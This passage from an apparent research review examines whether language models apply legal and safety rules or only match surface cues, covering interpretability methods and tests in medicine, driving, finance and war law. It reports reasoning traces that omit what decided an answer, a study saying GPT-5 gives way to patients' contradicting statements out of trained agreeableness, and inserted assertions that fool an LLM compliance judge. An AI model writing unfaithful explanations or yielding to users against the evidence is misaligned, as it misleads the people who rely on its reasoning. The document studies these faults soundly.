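Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer with little step-by-step work, so its answers may depend little on the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites studies, including one by Emmons and colleagues, that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that answers depend more on the trace in problems that require more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason.

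A model might judge the empty ambulance case in one step and then write an explanation that played no part in the judgment. It is much less likely to calculate a family's tax from nine linked sections without writing down the intermediate amounts. If it writes that taxable income is $30,000 and then applies the rate to that figure, the trace is probably part of the calculation. A researcher can check by changing the figure in the trace to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing the model's accuracy with and without written steps.

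A trace's length alone does not show that the model needed it. Models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and in the trade-secret study, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues found that most models wrote more when their answers were wrong.

Even when a model needs its reasoning trace to reach an answer, the trace can omit the factor that decided one of its steps. In a tax calculation, the trace may accurately show how the model did the sums but misstate why the model treated a relative as a dependant. Many legal questions depend on a classification like this, which a model can make in a single step and justify either way.

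## Evidence from inside the model

When a trace leaves out what decided a classification, researchers can look for it in the model's computation. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them through dozens of layers before it produces each word. Researchers who run the model themselves can read or change these numbers. They can also hide parts of the input and measure how the probability of each answer changes. Outsiders cannot do most of this with the leading commercial models, so the evidence comes mainly from small open models.

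### Splitting a verdict into contributions

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured how much each phrase in a case contributes to a model's verdict. They recorded the model's score for the verdict under every combination of hidden and visible phrases, which for ten phrases means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For a one-token verdict, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that token. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 3 to about 95 per cent.

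Suppose the bridge question describes a four-tonne ambulance with a patient on board, and the verdict is "may cross". A model might produce these scores:

| Visible phrases | Score for "may cross" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "Ambulance" | 1 |
| "Patient on board" | 0.5 |
| Both | 3 |

"Ambulance" contributes 1 by itself and "patient on board" contributes 0.5. If the phrases worked separately, the score with both visible would be 1.5. It is 3, so the combination contributes another 1.5. In general, the contribution of a set of phrases S is

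I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum covers every subset T of S, v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases. For the pair, this gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The full method also allows "or" contributions, which count once if at least one phrase in a set is visible. It chooses the mixture of "and" and "or" contributions with the smallest total strength.

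Annotators then mark each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Relevant phrases directly support the verdict, irrelevant ones give details such as the time of day, and forbidden ones are misleading, such as another defendant's acts. An "and" contribution counts as reliable if its set includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The strength of an "or" contribution is split equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' portions count as reliable. The final measure is the reliable strength divided by the total strength, ignoring plus and minus signs.

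In the bridge example, "patient on board" is relevant. If the annotators marked "ambulance" as irrelevant, the reliable contributions would be 0.5 and 1.5, or 67 per cent of the total. If they marked it as forbidden, the joint contribution of 1.5 would become unreliable and the reliable share would drop to 17 per cent, even though the model had not changed.

### The assault case

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two that specialise in law, SaulLM-7B-Instruct and BAI-Law-13B. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each task had 100 cases, drawn from two English and three Chinese datasets. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases per case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers marked them by majority vote. By this measure, more than half of the effects were unreliable in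 both the general and the legal models.

In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly gave "assault" as Andy's crime, but only 41.5 per cent of the effects behind that verdict were reliable. The table shows what some single phrases contributed to the score.

| Phrase | Whose act or its result | Annotators' label | Contribution to "assault" |
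|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | Relevant | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy's | Relevant | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob's | Forbidden | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob's | Forbidden | +0.19 |
| "death" | Bob's | Forbidden | −1.04 |

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to associate verdicts with striking words, such as the names of weapons, instead of with who did what. That would be surface matching, and the large contribution from Bob's shovel is some evidence for it. But the three contributions from Bob's side almost cancel, adding up to +0.08. Combinations of phrases could add to this, so the best check is to compare the score for the full text with the score when all four of Bob's phrases are hidden. The method already requires both scores, as part of its 1,024.

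Whether Bob's acts are irrelevant to Andy's crime is also debatable. The two are co-defendants who had deceived Charlie together, and many legal systems can hold one attacker responsible for what another does in a joint attack. Three of the 16 annotators marked Bob's "hit" as relevant to Andy, and one marked "death" as relevant.

Some of the difference between SaulLM's scores in the assault case and another case may come from the rule for counting reliable effects. In the other case, Andy punches Bob, who falls into a coma, and SaulLM's reliable share was 76.9 per cent. As in the assault case, four of the ten phrases are relevant, but the other six are irrelevant and none is forbidden. Of the 45 possible pairs of phrases, 30 would count as reliable in the punch case and only 14 in the assault case, so a pair picked at random is more likely to count as reliable in the punch case.

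A robbery case gives clearer evidence of a fault in SaulLM. The model gave the crime as "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but answered "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. This failed invariance test is visible from the answers alone. The reliable share stayed between 81 and 85 per cent for all five occupations, so it did not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

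### What an exact fit can establish

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the contributions they compute reproduce the model's score for every combination of hidden phrases. They take this as partial support for treating the contributions as the model's inference patterns. But the proof holds for any function of the masked inputs. With ten phrases there are 1,024 scores to reproduce and at least as many adjustable contributions, so even 1,024 random numbers could be reproduced exactly.

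The paper's better evidence is that a few contributions are much larger than the rest, which would not be true of random numbers. In the punch case, SaulLM's 50 strongest contributions had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The weaker contributions still add up to about 10, compared with 3.9 for the top 50. They may largely cancel one another, but the reliable share leaves out the weakest ones.

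A compact description of a model's scores also doesn't reveal how the model computes them. A spreadsheet formula and a language model that gave the same scores for every masked version would have the same possible decompositions. One set of scores can even have several equally compact decompositions. Suppose a solver applies the bridge rule perfectly, and its score for "may not cross" is 1 for a four-tonne vehicle without a patient and 0 otherwise. These two decompositions both fit:

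- "Four tonnes" contributes +1, and its combination with "patient on board" contributes −1.
- "Four tonnes or patient on board" contributes +1, and "patient on board" contributes −1.

This also affects the study's finding that, in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, positive and negative contributions cancelled out between 63 and 98 per cent of the total strength. Chen, Huang and colleagues interpret this cancellation as a sign of ambiguity or noise. Their formula adds up "and" and "or" contributions separately before it measures cancellation. The perfect solver would show 100 per cent cancellation with the first decomposition above and 0 per cent with the second. Any rule with an exception can produce this kind of cancellation, because the exception has to undo what the general rule does.

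Masking causes a further problem because it gives the model input that it never saw in its original training. The method hides a phrase by replacing its internal representation with a constant, which is trained to make the contributions as sparse as possible. Some masked versions also turn the prompt into a strange legal question. If the text hides everything Andy did but still describes Bob's attack with the shovel, and the prompt asks what crime Andy committed, "assault" is a sensible guess. The shovel's contribution may partly reflect that guess, which the model doesn't need to make when it sees the full text.

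### Scored before any reasoning

One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a reasoning model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Most of the strong contributions in the study came from single phrases or small sets of phrases, and Chen, Huang and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that language models can reason in long chains. But they apparently scored this model before it had written any reasoning. They calculate the probability of the verdict directly after the prompt, and they describe no step in which a model writes out its reasoning first. In the prompt they print for their case studies, they ask for the charge in one word and end with "The specific charge is".

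The result therefore concerns the model's immediate guess. A reasoning model might guess "assault" because of the shovel, then write out who did what and correct itself. The cases also needed little reasoning, because the experts had chosen simple, unambiguous ones. If Andy punches Bob into a coma, the punch and the coma are nearly enough to identify the crime, so a careful lawyer would also rely on a few phrases.

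### Detecting legal factors

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, searched the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B for the 26 trade-secret factors from the CATO scheme, which also provided the staged task on distinguishing precedents. They used other language models to write and label thousands of short passages that each express one factor, for example by describing a company that leaves its specifications on an unprotected shared drive. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a factor is present.

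The probes had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, without any language model, also came close to 1. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the probes therefore don't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it.

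They also used sparse autoencoders, programs that re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best single feature for each factor had an AUC of at least 0.86. Some of these features seem to represent only a topic rather than the legal concept, because the same feature was sometimes the best detector for two different factors. For example, the scheme has one factor for information that someone could learn by taking a product apart and another for information that the defendant actually learned that way. In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 was the best detector for both. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, a single feature was the best detector both for information available from public sources and for the plaintiff's own disclosure in a public forum.

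A detector can score high and still miss these distinctions. Passages in which reverse engineering is only possible make up about 4 per cent of the comparison passages for the factor "actually reverse-engineered". A detector that could not tell possible from actual reverse engineering, but made no other mistakes, would still have an AUC of about 0.98. A better test would compare only those two factors, using passages with nearly the same words.

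### A feature for stating legal rules

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences that reasoning models write. Nine models answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, and the autoencoder grouped the sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model. OpenAI's o4-mini then named each category based on examples from it.

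One of the 15 categories for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is "Stating Legal Rules", described as containing sentences that recall legal doctrines and definitions, such as the requirements of the plain view doctrine. Six of the other models also have a legal category, with names such as "Issue Spotting", "Recalling Legal Doctrines" and "Applying Legal Rules to Facts". The models' activations therefore distinguish legal sentences from other kinds, such as arithmetic or expressions of doubt.

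It is less clear that the category represents the act of stating a rule. The example that activates it most strongly says that an insurance adjuster knew a pedestrian was entitled to compensation but told him he wasn't, and that this could be fraud. That sentence applies a rule to facts, so the category may just collect sentences about law. When a person independently named the 15 categories for another model, the names tended to describe subject matter, while o4-mini's described a reasoning function, though 14 of the 15 pairs of names matched at least partly. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites a warning by Ma and colleagues that many supposed reasoning features may track typical words and phrases in written reasoning.

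Venhoff and colleagues also trained a vector for each category. They added these vectors to the activations of a base model, the version before reasoning training, at points where it and the reasoning-trained version disagreed on the next token. For models whose reasoning training used reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the two versions. The choice of category mattered, because choosing one at random recovered only 20 to 28 per cent in the two models tested.

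But all these tests were in mathematics. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model with the "Stating Legal Rules" category, the method recovered only 13 to 32 per cent of the gap, depending on the test. These results don't show whether the legal vector would help a model apply a rule. A direct experiment would add the vector while the model answered questions about the bridge, and check whether the model was right more often about the empty ambulance and the bakery van.

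### Switching neurons off

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tried to find the parts of a model that legal questions depend on. A neuron is a single unit in the network. In each of seven open models, the researchers estimated how much the probability of the correct answer would fall without each neuron, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the probability's sensitivity to that activation. They then switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the highest estimates.

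Switching off these neurons cut Qwen3-14B's score on CaseHOLD, the test in which a model picks the missing holding from five options, from 70.8 to 0.2 per cent. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 71.0. The first set clearly mattered, but probably not because it contained legal knowledge. A model with no legal knowledge could still score about 20 per cent by guessing, so a score near zero suggests that the model could no longer give a usable answer.

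In Qwen3-14B, switching off the top neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation. In three other models, the effects were much more confined to the chosen task. In every model, once the neurons shared by all seven tasks were excluded, each task's remaining neurons mainly affected that task. The three legal tests, from China, the United States and Switzerland, shared relatively many neurons. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons are involved in legal tasks across jurisdictions, although legal vocabulary could produce the same overlap.

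The random controls were not always stable. Switching off random neurons raised Qwen3-8B's score on LEXam, the Swiss exam collection, from 14 to 44 per cent. This is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of Swiss law, so the original score was probably low for another reason, such as the way the model presented its answers.

### Circuits for steps and shortcuts

A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out part of a computation. Researchers have traced circuits mostly for questions with a few clear steps, such as "What is the capital of the country where Mozart was born?" A model can first identify the country as Austria and then recall its capital, or it can go directly from Mozart to Vienna, a city often mentioned with him in its training data. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports a study in which models'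 performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced circuits for 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019. Components in roughly the first third of the layers seemed to retrieve the first fact. A cluster in the middle possibly combined it with the second, and the last layers passed the result towards the answer. The tracing was meant to show why changing one fact inside a model often fails to change the answers that depend on it. In the bridge example, a developer might edit a model so that it correctly states the new limit of five tonnes, but it might still answer that the empty ambulance may not cross.

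A model may also use the steps and the shortcut together. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes work by Dutta and colleagues in which models worked through a problem step by step while also solving it by a shortcut, and the two pathways merged in later layers. If models handle legal questions the same way, there may be no single answer to which method a model used when it let an ordinary ambulance with a patient cross, because both pathways favour that result.

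None of these circuit studies tested legal rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that researchers are still far from explaining how the largest models reason. Tracing a circuit also takes a lot of work for each example. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) moves closer to reasoning models by studying circuits across several written steps of a deduction. Earlier work mostly studied questions that the model answered immediately.

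### A test on a current reasoning model

To repeat the phrase analysis on a large reasoning model, researchers would have to score the verdict after the trace. They would need new traces for each masked version of a case, because a reused trace would repeat the facts they had hidden. They would also need several traces per version, since the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. With 20 traces for each of 1,024 versions of each case, 100 cases would take about two million traces.

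Edits that keep the text complete and natural would take less work and avoid the strange text that masking produces. In the assault case, researchers could swap the names so that Bob has the axe and Andy the shovel. Every phrase the annotators marked would remain, but Andy's crime should change from assault to a homicide offence. They could also remove Bob's attack, which should leave the verdict on Andy the same. Lawyers would need to decide the correct verdict for each version in advance, including whether Andy and Bob are responsible for each other's acts.

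The internal part of the test requires the model's weights, so the developer would have to run it unless the model is open. Researchers could use one set of cases to find a feature that tracks who used the shovel, then change that feature in new cases without changing the text. If the model uses the feature to decide who committed the homicide, the verdict should move from one man to the other. The model should still answer unrelated questions normally after this change, and changing random features by the same amount should not move the verdict. The researchers would also have to make the change both before and after the model writes its trace, because a model that has already written "Bob used the shovel" can read the fact from its own text.

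## Tests in medicine, driving and other safety-critical fields

Researchers can test commercial models by changing a question and comparing the answers, even though they cannot look inside most of them. They have done this in medicine, driving, finance and military planning, where a model that follows the usual pattern in an unusual case can do serious harm.

### Medical questions without the expected answer

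In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68. The patient's condition was the same in both versions, so the researchers expected a model that reasoned about medicine to do equally well on both.

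| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, option replaced | Drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table differ on which models got the middle three results. The figures here come from the text and match the drops for GPT-4o and Claude reported in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

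The new format may simply be harder, because a solver has to decide that none of the remaining options is good enough, rather than only find the most plausible one. No people took the altered questions, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen.

A simple calculation shows that the effect could be large. Suppose a solver gives each of four options a plausibility score. Wrong options score 0 on average and right ones 2.5, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the solver picks the option with the highest score, it is right about 91 per cent of the time. Now suppose the right option is missing, and the solver answers "none" only when all three remaining scores are below 1.25, halfway between the two averages. It is then right about 72 per cent of the time (0.894³). Its accuracy falls by 19 points, even though its medical knowledge is the same in both versions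 and it uses no clues in the wording.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered 63 of the original questions correctly but were 17 questions apart on the altered ones, a gap that difficulty alone does not explain. DeepSeek-R1 may have worked out the answer before looking for it among the options, or Claude may have had a stronger bias against choosing "none". Adding "none" to the original questions as an extra wrong option would help measure that bias. Molfetta and colleagues also found that a similar substitution lowered medical scores, so the problem is not confined to these six models.

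### Current models with no options at all

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the answer options from medical test questions. They tested fourteen models in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7 per cent on the ordinary version of MedQA, compared with 87 per cent for human experts. When the options were removed from 2,576 questions in three medical tests, the average score of twelve of the models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

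Blind guessing explains little of this difference. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3 per cent implies that k is about 76 per cent, so guessing accounts for only 6 of the 31 points. Clues in the options could account for some of the rest. But recognising a drug's name is also easier than recalling it, for doctors as well as models, and a question that asks which of four statements is true has no single answer without the statements.

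Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9 per cent, though a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points with the options visible and 14.5 points without them.

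Even so, every model gave most of its correct answers to questions it could not reconstruct from the options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity does not explain most of each model's score. They are probably right, although a model might remember the answer to a question it cannot reconstruct.

### Cases built to defeat the usual diagnosis

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep applying a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of inflexibility in language models. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a sensitivity test for it, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases.

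Each pair of cases starts with a patient's story that supports one diagnosis. The second story keeps most of the details but replaces the evidence that distinguishes this disease from its closest rival, so the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. For example, a breathless, frightened patient might seem to be having a panic attack, but a swollen calf and recent surgery would point towards a blood clot in the lung. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gave the same diagnosis for both cases, counting only pairs in which it got the first case right.

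The published scores are enough to calculate how often the model found the new diagnosis, which the trap rate does not show. Every column of figures below except the first gives percentages of the pairs in which the model got the first case right.

| Model | First case right, per cent of all pairs | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave the correct new one | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
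| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that more capable models have stronger habits and are therefore more likely to fall into the trap. The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude only weakly supports this. Claude kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but found the new one no more often, because it named a third disease more often.

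A trap rate of about 50 per cent is also weaker evidence of surface matching than it may seem. The researchers chose cases in which the source data gave the two diseases probabilities within half a percentage point of each other. A model that could not tell the two apart and picked one at random would have a trap rate of 50 per cent even if its first answer had no influence. The better evidence is that, in altered cases where the model chose one of the two diseases, GPT-5 chose the old one 64 per cent of the time and Gemini 75 per cent. Surface matching would produce that tilt, because most of the story still resembles the first case. Errors in the answer key probably explain little of it, since four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96 per cent of them valid.

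Newer models had lower trap rates on *MamaBench* (2026), a similar test on the health of mothers and children. The rates ranged from 25.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 50.4 per cent for GLM-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 25.8 per cent. The cases are different, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved. *MamaReason* (2026) points out that a pair in this test can differ in several observations at once, and a failure on such a pair does not show which one the model overlooked.

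Letting GPT-4o consult medical texts through an ordinary search did not help on MamaBench. The two cases in a pair share most of their words, so the search results barely changed when the decisive evidence did. A search method designed to cover that evidence lowered Claude's trap rate to 20.3 per cent.

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers read GPT-5's explanations and found that it sometimes relied on phrases such as "no significant" and classified a positive result as negative. It also confused evidence that a treatment does not work with a lack of evidence either way. The first error looks like surface matching, though rewording the phrase and asking again would test this better than reading the explanation.

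*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added patient statements to cases whose objective data contradicted them. GPT-5 changed its answer in nine cases, and the three other leading models stayed correct in five of those. The study attributes GPT-5's errors to training that rewards agreeableness. The other models' correct answers show that those five cases were answerable, but they do not explain why GPT-5 got them wrong.

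HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found models accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The study tested 21 models on 29 cases, and medical students scored each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. A model that names the right disease without considering alternatives may have matched the symptoms to a typical case. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because a list offers more chances to make a mistake than a single name does.

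### From a road scene to a traffic rule

Before deciding what to do, a self-driving car has to work out which rules apply to its surroundings, whereas a medical question already specifies the decision to be made. Jian, Yu and colleagues studied this step using Chinese traffic law in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026). They divided five legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 categories for describing a traffic scene, such as types of junction, road works and weather. They then had a small model, Qwen3-8B, identify which categories each provision applied to. A car could use the categories that matched its surroundings to look up the relevant provisions.

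Ordinary text search makes this link poorly because it looks for passages that resemble the description of the scene, and a rule can apply without resembling it. In Jian and colleagues' example, a search for "work zone" may return general speed limits instead of the special limits and traffic controls for road works. The bridge rule could be missed for the same reason. A car's camera might report a white van with flashing lights, but the rule refers to the vehicle's weight and whether it is carrying a patient.

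The model's background knowledge caused a related error. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", even when the provision specified neither. Jian and colleagues suggest that it relied on what usually occurs together on real roads rather than on the conditions in the law, which would be surface matching.

The table compares six methods on this matching task.

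| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model with reasoning switched on | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
| Model trained on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with ordinary text search | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Written definition of each category | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Learned prompt for each category | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

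By itself, the model found nearly all the applicable categories, but about four in five of the categories it chose were wrong. The researchers' method, in the last row, attaches a short prompt to each category and tunes that prompt during training. Written definitions drawn from the legal texts worked almost as well. The model may therefore have struggled largely because it lacked information about what each category means in law, and larger models might need less help.

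Jian and colleagues also had systems write out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of scene categories. They scored the results partly by counting words shared with a reference text, which can hide a dangerous mistake. "Overtake in the work zone" has an F1 of 0.83 against "do not overtake in the work zone", because all five of its words are among the reference's seven. They scored obligations and prohibitions separately, which should catch some errors of this kind.

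### Two grades for one traffic sign

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in LLM judges. They showed GPT-4o pictures of 30 British traffic signs, many partly covered, and collected 4,680 descriptions of what the signs meant. One judge scored each description from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. A second, stricter judge decided only whether each description meant the same as a reference.

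One of the signs forbids stopping between 8 am and 8 pm. A description that says only that stopping is forbidden would read well and be mostly right, but a driver who relied on it would wrongly believe that the sign forbids stopping at 9 pm.

The strict judge rejected 373 descriptions that had scored above 7 on the lenient scale, which was 32 per cent of the high-scoring descriptions and 8 per cent of all descriptions. High scores were least reliable when little of the sign was visible. The strict judge rejected 57 per cent of high-scoring descriptions when 30 per cent or less of the sign was visible, compared with 22 per cent when the whole sign was visible. Which prompt seemed best also depended on the judge. Free step-by-step reasoning had the highest average on the lenient scale, but a fixed sequence of three steps produced the most descriptions that passed the strict test.

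Noe and colleagues compared the strict and lenient judges with human readers on 49 descriptions. The lenient judge's scores closely followed the readers' opinions (r = 0.81), while the strict judge was harsher than the readers. The references were also the researchers' own paraphrases, not the text of the regulations. Some of the rejected descriptions may therefore have been legally adequate. A lawyer could settle this by checking the 373 disputed descriptions against the regulations.

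### Answering without enough evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models recognise when images don't contain enough evidence to answer a question, as may happen when most of a sign is hidden. Each question in the paper's benchmark, DriveAnswer, comes with two sets of images from the same real drive. One set contains enough evidence to answer, while the other lacks something essential, such as the earlier images that would show whether a car is moving, so the model should decline.

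A model can answer correctly without evidence. Given a single image of a car outside a row of houses, it may answer that the car is stationary because most such cars are. An ordinary test would credit the model for matching the scene to a typical one, but DriveAnswer counts the answer as an error because the image does not support it.

The main test put 2,830 questions to five small open models. Gemma-4-12B did best. It answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly when given enough evidence and declined to answer 69 per cent when it wasn't, but it did both on the same question only 44 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did both on 17 per cent of the questions. On questions about motion, it was right 83 per cent of the time with enough evidence, but it did both on only 1 per cent because it almost never declined to answer without it.

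Training on similar pairs raised success on both halves to about 82 per cent for Gemma and Qwen. The share of insufficient image sets that Gemma answered anyway fell from 30 per cent to below 1 per cent. The models evidently could learn the distinction, but the training and test pairs were built by the same process, so the models may have learned only which kinds of image set call for declining in this benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues audited the benchmark for shortcuts and kept the training and test scenes separate, but a test with another kind of missing evidence, such as fog or a dirty lens, would show whether the skill transfers.

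DriveAnswer tests only answers to questions. A moving car cannot simply decline to act, and stopping in the road can be dangerous too.

### Assertions of compliance in financial advertising

Companies that advertise investments have a reason to choose words that will satisfy whoever checks them, whereas evidence in road scenes is usually missing by accident. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how well a model assesses such wording, using 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets and two British principles. One principle requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Checking for the required warnings is not enough, because a promotion can contain all of them and still mislead.

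An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, judged 74 per cent of the ordinary Consumer Duty cases correctly. Sarkar then added short assertions, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to promotions that broke the rule. The judge's accuracy fell to 27 per cent. On the other principle, its accuracy fell only from 96 to 92 per cent.

Simpler programs that compare the overall similarity of texts scored 67 per cent on the misleading Consumer Duty cases but only 50 per cent on ordinary cases, the same as guessing, so the higher score is not a good reason to prefer them. Sarkar explains that the assertions did not mislead these programs because they could not process assertions as evidence. A program that counted keywords got every misleading case wrong under the "fair, clear and not misleading" principle. All these figures are uncertain because there were only 28 misleading cases across the two principles.

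Sarkar calls the problem "compliance theatre", meaning that a firm uses the right phrases without changing its conduct. The judge may have been matching on surface wording, but it may also have treated the assertion as fact, and a client's ability to absorb a total loss would be relevant to whether the outcome was acceptable. One way to separate the two explanations would be to write that a *previous* client could absorb a total loss. If that sentence also led the judge to approve the promotion, the wording would be having an effect that its meaning does not justify.

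Sarkar also ran a second judge, kimi-k2.6, which hardly agreed with the first on the misleading Consumer Duty cases (κ = 0.16). Sarkar concludes that the fault lies in the model, not the test cases. But the low agreement doesn't show which judge was right.

### Mentioning the law of war and obeying it

A model's own answer can also contain the right legal phrases without applying the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 136 scenarios based on armed conflicts since 1945. Nine models had to recommend a course of action that complied with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. In some scenarios, a military target stood close to a hospital or a cultural site.

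Li and colleagues separately measured how many of the applicable legal constraints each model mentioned and how many it obeyed. They also tested five of the models with reasoning modes switched on. The table shows percentages for those five.

| Model | Mentioned, no reasoning | Obeyed, no reasoning | Obeyed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
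| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2 | 38.5 | 42.4 |

Reasoning raised compliance by an average of 3.8 points, which cut violations by about a quarter to a third for the four larger models. Li and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it included more legal considerations, such as whether a target was a protected site. They add that these considerations make violations less likely even when the final choice stays the same. That is hard to accept, because a consideration that does not change a choice cannot make it lawful.

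A model could mention a rule without applying it, for example by writing a careful paragraph about civilian casualties and then recommending the attack it would have recommended anyway. Models must also have obeyed some rules without mentioning them, since every model obeyed more constraints than it mentioned.

Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to notice that it applies, but the published averages cannot confirm this. Out of every 100 constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned about 90 and violated eight. All eight violations could involve constraints it did not mention, which would support the conclusion, but they could also all involve constraints it did mention. Publishing both measures for each constraint would show how many of the violated constraints the model had mentioned.

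Changing a decisive fact would test more directly whether a model applies a legal rule. For example, one version of a scenario could place two civilians near a target and another two hundred, which greatly changes the legal balance. A model that wrote the same paragraph about proportionality and recommended the same attack in both versions would be mentioning the rule without applying it.

Missing evidence was a problem in this field too. When Li and colleagues hid more than 40 per cent of the information in a scenario, the models seldom asked for clarification. They often relied on the simple figures that remained, such as the number of troops on each side.

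### How firmly each answer can be checked

The tests differ in what establishes the right answer.

| Test | What the answer key relies on | What remains open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Altered medical exam questions | The exam's key and a clinician's review | Whether a remaining option is also defensible |
| Paired diagnoses | A database of diseases and symptoms, checked by physicians | Whether the remaining symptoms still support the old diagnosis |
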